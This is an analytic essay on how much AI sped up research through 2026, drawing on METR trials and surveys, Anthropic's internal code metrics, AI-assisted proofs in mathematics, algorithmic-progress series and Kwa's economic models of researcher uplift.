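Each time Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to speed up code that trains a small AI system as much as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speedup of about 3 times, and by April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had reached a speedup of about 52 times. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times.

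The 52-fold speed-up describes how fast the finished code runs. It doesn't mean that Claude worked 52 times faster than a person, or 13 times faster than one who reached a 4-fold speed-up. Anthropic says the multiple depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved, and that nobody should read it as a speed-up of real training. It finds it more informative to compare this year's model with last year's, and both with a person working on the same code. That seems right, although a person with a week instead of a day might also get well past 4.

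Anthropic's April 2026 weak-supervision project was closer to research. The problem was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise the training of a stronger one. Success meant closing the gap between the weaker model's performance on its own and the stronger model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. A team of Claude agents that proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared findings closed 97%.

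The agents took 800 cumulative hours and used about $18,000 of computing power. Two people working 40-hour weeks put in 80 hours between them, so the agents spent ten times as many hours to close four times as much of the gap. At $50 to $100 an hour, the two researchers' time would have cost $4,000 to $8,000, not counting any computing power they used. The agents therefore closed less of the gap per hour and were not obviously cheaper. Their advantage was throughput, since ten agents can put in 800 hours in less than three and a half days. Humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Ideas in AI research often work on small models and fail on large ones, so the failure to transfer cleanly makes the 97% considerably less impressive.

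Anthropic also gives two examples from its daily work. In one, an upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude traced the cause to one obscure setting in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that this would have taken a person two to three days. In the other, Claude made more than 800 fixes to a class of software errors, which the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years. The human times are only estimates, and Anthropic has an incentive to choose examples that flatter its product. Still, both examples are real work rather than tests, and it is easy to see whether a fix worked.

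### Studies of ordinary work

Studies of people at their usual jobs have found much smaller gains, and the best-known one found a slowdown. Between February and June 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced developers working on open-source software they knew well. The developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly assigned each one to be done with or without AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%). The developers believed AI had sped them up, overestimating its benefit by about 40 percentage points.

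That trial is out of date because it tested the tools of early 2025, when the best models had time horizons under two hours. Its finding about perception is still relevant because so much of the later evidence comes from asking people how much faster they feel.

METR started a follow-up trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The 10 developers who had also been in the original trial now took 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new ones took 4% less (METR, 2026). Both confidence intervals include no effect. METR regards the figures as unreliable because the design depended on developers being willing to do half their tasks without AI, and many no longer were. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that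 would take 20 by hand, and another never completed a task without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers more reluctant.

All of this removes the people and tasks that gain most, so METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than the one it measured. Timing tasks had also become difficult, because a developer who starts an agent and then works on something else can't easily say how long the first task took.

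Between February and April 2026, METR then surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and founders. It asked how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI (speed) and how much more useful their work had become to their team (value). The median reported gain was 3 times in speed, but only 1.4 to 2 times in value, depending on how METR worded the question.

Gains in speed and value can differ because AI changes which tasks people do. Suppose a researcher finishes in one week what would once have taken three, but half of that work is interactive charts and tidy-up jobs that were never worth doing by hand. The speed gain is 3, but the gain in value is only a little over 1.5. A field's progress depends on the value of its research, so the lower figure is more relevant to the throughput argument.

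Even that figure may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. METR's own staff, who know about the 40-point error, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR examined seven people who claimed gains of tenfold or more on at least two of its questions. Two had published work that METR could inspect, and METR is confident that both overstated their gains.

For its November update, METR graded models' work instead of relying on self-reports. It asked models to design new evaluations for its researchers to use, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In the same week, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company's models do worse on tasks from its employees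 than on METR's original tasks.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the difference between models' horizons on companies' internal tasks and horizons based on METR's results. At 80% reliability, the companies' data put the internal horizon at about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes for Google. Horizons extrapolated from METR's results for matching models are 33 and 41 times longer, or roughly nine and six hours, but these were converted from other benchmark scores rather than measured directly. Part of the gap may also come from how human time is counted. If the companies count the time an employee who knows the code would need, this would account for a factor of 5 to 18, based on METR's comparison of contractors with maintainers, and leave a factor of roughly 2 to 8.

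### Why the two kinds of evidence disagree

In the code-optimisation test, an agent can find out in minutes whether a change helped, so it can try a hundred ideas, discard 95 and lose only computing time. It has no similar way to check whether a planned evaluation would be useful to METR, because only METR's researchers can judge that. An agent that lacks quick feedback has to succeed without trial and error, and producing more output gives it little advantage.

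Companies also use the same signal to train models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works best when a computer can recognise success, and much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics has come from it. Companies could train on any task that a benchmark can grade automatically. METR acknowledges in its list that this makes it hard to build a gradable test that doesn't overstate how well models would do at real work.

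The studies also measure different people's time. A benchmark counts only what the model does. At work, somebody has to describe the task, read the result and deal with the failures. Suppose a task takes a person H hours alone, describing it and checking the result take c hours, and the agent succeeds with probability p. If the person does the task by hand whenever the agent fails, the speed-up is

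H / (c + (1 − p)H)

If an eight-hour task takes two hours to describe and check, an agent that succeeds half the time speeds up the work by a factor of only 1.3. The factor rises to 2.2 at 80% success and 4 at 100%. Provided the person has something else to do while waiting, making the agent ten times faster would save them no time, but making it more reliable or its work quicker to check would save hours.

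The formula also allows for a slowdown. If p is smaller than c/H, which is 25% here, the person would have been faster working alone. This may have happened in METR's 2025 trial. The developers knew their software very well, so H was small, but explaining its unwritten rules to a model took no less time.

It is hard to tell whether models' performance on ordinary work is catching up with their benchmark results. Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded in 76% of its staff's most open-ended coding sessions in May 2026, 50 percentage points more than six months earlier. In another of its tests, Mythos Preview suggested a better next step than the researcher's in 64% of 129 cases where the researcher had taken a wrong turn. Where the researcher had chosen well, models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. But another copy of Claude judged all of these results, which may have biased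 them in Claude's favour. On the evaluation-design task, which people at METR scored, the best models went from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict.

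## Has the pace of discovery risen?

If AI saves researchers as much time as the more favourable studies suggest, results should be arriving faster in the fields that use it most. In 2026 they seemed to be. On 20 May, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs in a set of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed and was one of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

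Breakthroughs like these can't show by themselves whether the pace of discovery has risen. People solved famous problems before language models existed, and might have solved some of these soon anyway. Companies announce their successes and say much less about their failures. There is also no common scale for comparing a theorem about prime numbers with a faster chess program.

A long series of results gives a fairer test. Let y be the number of problems that people have solved from a fixed list by time t. If the pace is constant, y = a + bt. If it changes at time T, then

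y = a + bt + c × max(0, t − T)

The pace is b before T and b + c afterwards, so c is the change of slope. The second formula has more numbers to adjust, so it always fits at least as well as the first. Statisticians therefore prefer it only if it fits much better. Epoch AI used this kind of test to check whether AI capabilities had accelerated. A change of slope also reflects any help from AI, even help that nobody credits. But it doesn't identify the cause, and detecting it takes many events. If people solve two problems a year from some list, they solve one on average in six months. At double the pace they would solve two, a difference too small to distinguish from luck.

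### Lists of open problems

For *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026), METR looked for changes of slope in every data series it could find, assuming that AI's effects might be visible from January 2026. It counted any advance in public knowledge as a discovery, including a more efficient version of an existing program. AI agents collected and analysed the data. METR audited their work but warns that mistakes probably remain, and it calls its observations "very loose". It found a sharp acceleration in reports of software flaws, a likely one in mathematics, and no clear one in optimisation (making algorithms faster or better).

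For mathematics, METR used lists of problems that people compiled before AI could solve any of them, so nobody could have chosen the problems to suit a model.

| List | Problems | Solved by August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hilbert's problems (1900) | 28, counting sub-questions | 12, the last in 1998 |
| Smale's problems (1998) | 18 | 5, one of them in 2026 |
| Millennium Prize Problems (2000) | 7 | 1, in 2002–2003 |
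| The Open Problems Project (computational geometry) | 78 | 17: 13 by 2010, then one each in 2015, 2019, 2023 and 2024 |
| Ben Green's 100 open problems (since 2018) | 101, as METR counts them | 13 from 2019 to 2025, then two and a half in 2026 |

AI contributed to three of these solutions, all in 2026. Claude Fable 5 found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a problem on Smale's list about when polynomial maps can be reversed. Liam Price and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro settled one of Green's problems, and OpenAI's Astra model settled half of another. METR reasonably calls this weak evidence of acceleration. Green's problems were previously solved at a rate of just under two a year, and at that rate the chance of three or more solutions within eight months is about one in eight, even if the half solution counts as a whole one.

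Erdős left many more problems, enough for a series, but their solutions are hard to date. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a website that records which of them are open, and he warns that a problem's status may change there weeks, months or decades after someone solved it. METR therefore used the year of the paper that Bloom cites for each solution, and it regards even this as very weak evidence. The resulting series rises in 2024 and again in 2026, when solutions credited to AI became very common. METR has no good explanation for the rise in 2024, which came before models were much use in research mathematics. If something other than AI raised the rate then, it might also explain part of the increase in 2026.

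January may also have been too early a breakpoint for mathematics. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, 4% of new mathematics papers on the preprint server arXiv acknowledged using AI in April 2026, and 25% did in August. Only 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research. Some of the increase may come from authors becoming more willing to admit it. But if most mathematicians started using AI in the summer, a study that ended in August would have missed most of the effect.

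### Seven series for better algorithms

METR also followed seven measures of algorithmic progress, most of which go back many years.

| Series | What it measures | Record | AI's credited part |
|---|---|---|---|
| nanoGPT speedrun | Time to train a small language model to a set standard on fixed hardware | About 700-fold better since 2019 | Five contributions, a small share of the total |
| CIFAR-10 speedrun | Time to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy on one chip | About 2 seconds | The latest recognised record, 23% faster than the one before |
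| Stockfish | Strength of a chess program on fixed hardware | About 50 rating points a year since 2013 | One change that made the code 0.6% faster |
| Matrix-multiplication exponent | How the work of multiplying two large tables of numbers grows with their size | 2.8074 in 1969, 2.3755 in 1990, 2.3713 in 2024 | None |
| Gurobi | Speed of a commercial program for planning and scheduling problems | Gains of 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% in 2022–2025 | None |
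| MIPLIB | Best known solutions to a public library of such problems | Largest waves of improvements in 2019–2020 | None stated |
| Hutter Prize | Compression of a gigabyte of Wikipedia | No new record since October 2023 | None |

None of the seven shows a clear change of slope, but some change so rarely that they could hardly have shown one by August. Gurobi is updated once a year, and its last figure is from 2025. The matrix exponent improved only six times between 2010 and 2024, so a year and a half without another improvement is normal. The Hutter Prize often goes years without a new record.

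The best evidence comes from the chess engine Stockfish. Its developers change it constantly, and a tester has every version play 20,000 games against the same opponent. Even a modest acceleration in its improvement should be visible in the results, but there is none.

The two speedruns are harder to interpret. Progress on nanoGPT nearly stopped between January and August 2025 and has been regular since September. METR acknowledges that people may have been using AI without saying so. On CIFAR-10, AI set the latest record, but the improvement was no larger than many that people had made before, and the pace of progress has not changed.

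In January 2026, a team led by Yuksekgonul reported improving the best known result on all five optimisation problems it attempted, with a simple model and very little computing power. METR finds this puzzling, because if such gains were generally possible, the best public results on other problems should have been improving too.

### What has happened since August

Most of the year's largest results in mathematics came after METR's study. They also show more clearly how long the AI worked and what people did.

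In early August, OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Finding all ten cost about $2,000 in tokens, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, and people then wrote the papers with the same model's help. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not said how much it spent on problems the model failed to solve.

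OpenAI began training a new model on 28 August. By 21 September, it had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. One was the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem that asks whether the equations for a flowing fluid can break down. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that this took 10,000 agents 88 hours and cost millions of dollars in computing. If all the agents ran the whole time, they did a century of continuous work in under four days, about as close as anyone has come to putting the throughput argument into practice.

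But the agents built on an approach that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed, Scientific American reported. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had also spent almost a year on related problems, using AI heavily, and had a breakthrough on 15 August, according to Willison. In November they published a stronger result, in which the fluid's motion breaks down without any outside force. Much of OpenAI's rapid progress therefore came at the end of a longer line of work, and people using AI were already close.

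In October, OpenAI released 722 papers at once. It had given its model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups, so roughly 9% of the problems produced results if each group counts as one problem. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from one prompt to one agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that each result took, on average, about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive chatbot service. People contributed mainly by building the model and choosing the problems.

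Later that month OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), the models found the proof on 18 October and by the next day had translated it into Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

Three more results came from theoretical computer science:

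- **3SUM and shortest paths.** An internal Anthropic model found faster algorithms for two standard problems, and Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened the proof. Their paper, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (2026), lowers the exponents in the running times from 2 to 1.9992 and from 3 to 2.9995.
- **The Exponential Time Hypothesis.** This said that 3-SAT, a basic logic problem with n variables, takes a time that grows at least as fast as 2^(cn) for some fixed c above zero. OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted it in October. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input, according to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026).
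- **Spanning trees.** In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network in time proportional to its size, without using randomness. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra supplied the main ideas, and the three people checked, simplified and clarified them, as Aaronson (2026) recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

Such results may matter a great deal in theory but hardly affect practical speed. For a list of a billion numbers, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 saves less than 2% of the work, even if the new algorithm adds no other overhead. This helps explain how computer science could have an extraordinary autumn while practical measures such as Stockfish's strength stay on trend.

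The Riemann proof took more human guidance. It began in August, when Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. Claude failed, but found a smaller, new result about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which are the subject of the hypothesis. Two of the company's mathematicians then examined Claude's work, according to Anthropic.

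Alpöge led the later work. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his account of it. Alpöge was trying to combine two ideas that worked in a simpler setting, and he steered Claude to the right version of the full problem. From there, he says, Claude "far outpaced" him. His timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a result, to 16 November, less than six weeks later. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean community confirmed it the day after its release. In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Torres (2026) cites Quanta Magazine, which contrasts the months Alpöge spent guiding Claude with the single prompts behind most of OpenAI's October results. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) expects that extracting the proof's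 strategy will take some time.

These results change what METR's lists show. People solved four of Smale's problems between 1998 and 2025, or one every seven years. In 2026, AI helped solve three: the Jacobian conjecture, Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis. If solutions had kept arriving at random at the old rate, the chance of three or more by 20 November would have been about 1 in 3,000. This is strong evidence that the pace has risen for famous problems, but weaker evidence for mathematics as a whole, because companies aimed their models at these problems for their fame.

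Forecasters were also surprised. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Williams (2026) reports that a panel of forecasters with strong records had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year. Tao had recently suggested that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

### Why some fields sped up and others didn't

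Outside mathematics and the search for software flaws, it is hard to find much acceleration. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (June 2026) counted papers on arXiv and found that the number on artificial intelligence had more than quadrupled in recent years, while most other large fields had sped up only a little, if at all. Paper counts are a poor measure of discovery, but a general surge in science would probably have affected them. METR suggests four possible reasons why AI has sped up some kinds of discovery more than others.

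One possible explanation is that people have spent more on running models in some fields than in others. This may well apply to software flaws, since Anthropic alone offered up to $100 million in credits for finding and fixing them. It doesn't explain the difference between mathematics and optimisation. The ten August results in mathematics cost very little, whereas the AI researcher Jerry Tworek has remarked that people have used a great many tokens on nanoGPT with little result. The work on Navier–Stokes was expensive, but spending seems to help most once a model is already good at a kind of problem.

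Another possible explanation is that some problems are harder for models. Quick feedback explains much of the gap between benchmarks and ordinary work, but it can't be the whole reason here, because AI has not sped up the CIFAR-10 competition even though a computer can check a record in seconds.

The number of separate targets differs more. Mathematics has thousands of open problems, many of which few people have worked on for long. A model that succeeds on 9% of 4,000 problems produces hundreds of results, and the failures use only computing power. A speedrun is a single problem that skilled people have already worked on intensively, so a model with a 9% chance of improving the record will usually achieve nothing. Software is like mathematics in this respect, since it contains many separate flaws. Throughput helps most when successes on different problems add up and it doesn't matter which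 ones the model solves. The Riemann hypothesis is an exception, since it was a single problem that people had worked on for more than 150 years.

METR's third possible explanation for the flat series is secrecy. AI companies have a strong reason to hide better ways of training models, and they have disclosed only some of their gains. Google DeepMind did disclose in 2025 that its AlphaEvolve system had made one part of the code for its Gemini models 23% faster, which cut the models' training time by 1%. Anthropic also limits how much Claude Fable 5 will help with building frontier language models, which might hold back public work on nanoGPT. But a company would gain nothing by hiding an improvement to Stockfish, so secrecy can't explain every flat series.

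Secrecy also distorts the record in mathematics, in the opposite direction. Epoch AI notes that the most impressive solutions to Erdős problems have come from AI companies, which have disclosed little about their methods. Unless the companies report how many attempts they made, readers can't tell whether a rise in solutions reflects better models or more attempts. OpenAI's October release is unusual in giving that number.

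The last possible explanation is the quality of the data, since poor records tend to hide a change of slope. This is clearly a problem for mathematics, where sources differ even on the size of the October release. OpenAI reported 372 groups, Quanta Magazine reported 377 results, and Williams reported 706. Better records might therefore make the acceleration in mathematics clearer, but they would make no difference to Stockfish, which shows no acceleration even though its records are excellent.

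### A backlog or a lasting rate?

Even a sharp rise in solutions may be temporary if models are working through problems that happened to suit them. Historical ciphers are the clearest example. In autumn 2026, people using general-purpose models solved dozens of them. The engineer Carter Church needed six hours with GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals, according to AFP's *'Mixed feelings': AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026). Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps a list of unsolved ciphers, said in October that people had cracked most of it with AI since mid-September. A graph of solutions would show a steep rise, but that pace can't last because the supply of historical ciphers is limited.

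Mathematics differs because people keep posing new problems. Once a model has solved all the open problems it can, it can add only the share it can solve of the new ones posed each year. OpenAI's model solved about 9% of 4,000 problems. If mathematicians posed 200 similar problems a year, an invented figure, it would then solve about 19 a year. A successor that could solve 20% would add another burst of more than 400 solutions from the original 4,000 problems. A high rate of solutions can therefore last only if models keep improving or people pose new problems quickly.

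Some evidence suggests that models have been clearing a backlog. Scientific American describes AI companies as finding problems that seemed hard but were actually easy, with proofs that had always been within reach. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suggests that some problems stay open for lack of attention, because their reputation for difficulty discourages people from trying. He expects models to find more of these problems. The supply should start to run out once they have.

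However, the results became more important over the year, from the unit distance conjecture in May to Navier–Stokes in September and the Riemann hypothesis in November. If this were the main explanation, they should have become less important as models used up the best of the easy problems. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that people could reasonably suspect that the earlier successes were famous problems that turned out to be easy for AI, but that the Riemann hypothesis was different because people had named it in advance as a warning sign. That is a good argument against pure selection, but it rests on one problem. P versus NP, another Millennium problem, is still open.

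Some expect the pace to rise much further. METR reports that in August the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki predicted more than 1,000 proofs a month, growing quickly, and at least a million by the end of the year. To get from 1,000 in August to a million by December, the monthly number would have to grow more than fivefold each month. OpenAI's October release, the largest so far, contained far fewer proofs than that growth would require.

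New results can also create new problems to solve. Fortnow (2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that many proofs that a task is hard for computers assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis or a stronger version of it. Those proofs no longer show that the tasks are hard, so researchers have to reassess the difficulty of each one.

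## How much has AI sped up AI research?

AI companies keep their best training methods secret, so public contests such as the nanoGPT speedrun could miss most of the progress in AI research. The companies do publish some figures about their own work. The best known comes from Anthropic, whose engineers merged eight times as much code per day into the shared code the company uses in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before AI agents.

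Output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the merged code, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Anthropic gives the baseline as 2024 in one place and as 2021 to 2025 in another, but this makes little difference.

Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. In March 2026 it asked 130 of its research staff how their output with Mythos Preview compared with what they would have produced without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

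Neither number measures how much faster Anthropic's research was going. Researcher uplift is how many times more a researcher produces with AI. Research speed-up is how many times faster a whole laboratory or field advances, which also depends on computing power and other inputs. If every researcher at a company becomes three times as productive but they all have to queue for the same chips, the company won't advance three times as fast.

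### What eight times the code implies

Thomas Kwa, the first author of METR's original paper on time horizons, has tried to calculate the researcher uplift from the code figure. He presents the result as his own opinion, and others at METR dispute it. Claude checked his mathematics, but no second person did.

Kwa divides research into coding and everything else, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues. Let C be the amount of code a researcher produces, R the amount of everything else, and β the share of time that went on coding before AI. The simplest formula economists use for output that needs two inputs, known as Cobb–Douglas, gives research output Y as

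Y = C^β × R^(1 − β)

If AI multiplies code output by M and leaves the rest unchanged, the researcher uplift U is

U = M^β

With M = 8 and β = 0.5, U is the square root of 8, or 2.83.

The value of β is a guess, roughly the median of what people told Kwa they found reasonable. He keeps it fixed for simplicity, but it affects the uplift a good deal. The uplift would be exactly 2 if coding took only a third of researchers' time, and 3.5 if it took 60%.

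Amdahl's law would give a lower answer. It assumes that every result needs a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of thought, so speeding up half of a job eightfold makes the whole job only 1.8 times faster. The Cobb–Douglas formula assumes that researchers can partly replace one with the other. For example, when code is quick to write, they might test two ideas instead of spending an afternoon arguing about which is better.

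Economists measure how easily more of one input can make up for less of another with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). At σ = 0 the proportions are fixed, as in Amdahl's law. At σ = 1 the formula is Cobb–Douglas, and at higher values code replaces other work more easily. The general version is

Y = [β C^ρ + (1 − β) R^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Suppose AI makes a researcher g times faster at coding, per hour spent on it, and the researcher then divides their time so as to produce as much research as possible. Kwa shows that

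U = [β g^(σ − 1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ − 1))

M = g^σ / U^(σ − 1)

Anthropic has published M but not g. For any chosen σ, though, there are two equations and two unknowns. At σ = 2 and β = 0.5, they reduce to U = (g + 1)/2 and g² = 8U, which gives g = 4.8 and U = 2.9. Kwa's results for other values are similar:

| Elasticity σ | How much faster coding must be | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
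|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift barely depends on how well code substitutes for other work, because two effects nearly cancel. If code is a poor substitute, researchers move their time away from coding, so they could have produced eight times the code only if AI had made coding enormously faster. If code is a good substitute, they spend most of their time coding, and a smaller speedup is enough to produce that much code.

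The effects cancel this closely by coincidence. Kwa calculates that, for σ near 1, σ has no effect on the uplift when M is e², or about 7.4, which is close to 8. If code output rose to 20 times the baseline, the same equations would give an uplift of 3.4 at σ = 0.5 and 6.0 at σ = 2. So the method will become less precise if Anthropic's code output keeps growing.

Kwa also uses the eightfold figure to rule out fixed proportions (σ = 0) between coding and other research work. If half of research time is coding and the proportions are fixed, even instant coding would let researchers do at most twice as much of everything else, which would need twice as much code. They actually wrote eight times as much, so Kwa infers that code can replace a fair amount of other work. A sceptic could instead conclude from the same calculation that researchers are writing a lot of code they don't need.

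### Is all that code worth having?

AI probably speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code. A mistake in a script that draws one chart may do little harm, but a mistake in the code for a large training run can waste weeks. Kwa therefore tried a version in which the speed-up on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speed-up on low-stakes code. If researchers split their coding time equally between the two before AI, it would have to make them 23 times faster at low-stakes code and 2.8 times faster at high-stakes code for them to write eight times as many lines.

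The uplift in that case is 2.49, lower than before because most of the extra lines are low-stakes and worth less. As the low-stakes share of coding time goes from 30% to 90%, the uplift falls from 2.66 to 2.33. Kwa considers shares outside that range implausible.

AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. METR's trial of early 2025 provides a little evidence from ten developers who finished tasks both with and without AI. They added somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. Kwa's central estimate, which he calls sketchy, is 1.83. Dividing by 1.83 reduces the eightfold increase to 4.4-fold. In the version with two kinds of code, it reduces the uplift to between 1.84 and 2.08.

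He doubts that wordiness explains much more than that. Output per person was 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025, when AI already wrote most of Anthropic's code. It rose to 5.8 times the next quarter and 8 times the quarter after. The newer Claude models aren't much wordier than the older ones, so most of that later growth must have some other cause.

Some of the new code does work that nobody would have bothered with before. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks, and completely redoing a project's statistics for one sanity check. His formulas already account for some of this, since each extra line adds less value than the one before. He estimates that low-value code alone could bring the uplift below 2 only if AI were speeding people up more than twentyfold on code worth just 5% to 20% as much as ordinary code.

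The weakest assumption is probably that researchers divide their time well. Kwa's method uses their choices as evidence of what is valuable, but people may write more code because doing so with AI is fun. The developers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down, so researchers could easily misjudge where their time is best spent.

The effects of these problems also multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that AI's code is 1.5 times as wordy and that half of the output left after correcting for this has no research value. Neither assumption is extreme, but useful code output would then have risen only 2.7-fold, and the simple formula would give an uplift of 1.6. Kwa's central estimate of about 2.5 is reasonable, but his conclusion that the uplift is probably above 2 depends on data about code quality that only Anthropic has.

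The estimate could also be too low, because it assumes that AI helps only with code. If AI made researchers even 1.3 times faster at the rest of their work, the simple formula would give 3.2 instead of 2.83.

### From researcher uplift to research speed-up

AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes computing power that faster coding doesn't supply. Kwa uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt to allow for this:

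research speed-up = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (increase in computing power)^0.45

If computing power stays the same, the second factor is 1, so an uplift of 2.83 becomes a research speed-up of 2.83^0.55, or 1.77. The same formula can convert the other estimates.

| Basis | Researcher uplift | Research speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Eight times the code, but wordy and half of it useless | 1.6 | 1.3 |
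| Kwa's central estimate | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Eight times the code, all equally useful | 2.83 | 1.77 |
| Anthropic's staff poll of March 2026 | 4 | 2.1 |

The exponents are rough judgements about how much researchers and chips each contribute, so they aren't accurate to the second decimal place. But with any exponent below 1, the laboratory gains less than its individual researchers do. To double the pace of research with the same chips, AI would have to raise researchers' output 3.5-fold. Kwa thinks this essentially requires AI to do more than 90% of the coding.

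In April 2026, Anthropic wrote in the safety document for Mythos Preview that its acceleration was "well short of" a lasting doubling of its overall pace due to AI. That is compatible with Kwa's estimate, which was of the gain for researchers rather than for the whole company. The code figure was also lower in the last full quarter before April, at 5.8, which by the same steps implies an uplift of 2.4 and a research speed-up of 1.6.

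### An outside look at Anthropic

Estimating the speedup from lines of code requires many assumptions. Someone with access to a company's internal results can instead measure how fast its models are improving. The most complete attempt so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

METR's team, equal to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that they did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or its unreleased models.

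*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access and free tokens. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had offered a job to one member of the team, who declined it. A colleague without this conflict of interest reviewed their work.

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. This included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow research down. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but readers have to trust its judgement about evidence they can't see.

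The main public evidence is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale. METR estimates that since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved on this scale 1.9 times as fast as they did from March 2024 until then (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The interval allows for noise in the scores under one method of analysis. When METR varied the method, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, but METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. This judgement covers only well-specified tasks, the kind where models have had their most impressive results.

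When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, so comparing its models with theirs understates its progress. Only the first explanation would weaken the headline estimate, and the published data can't distinguish between the two.

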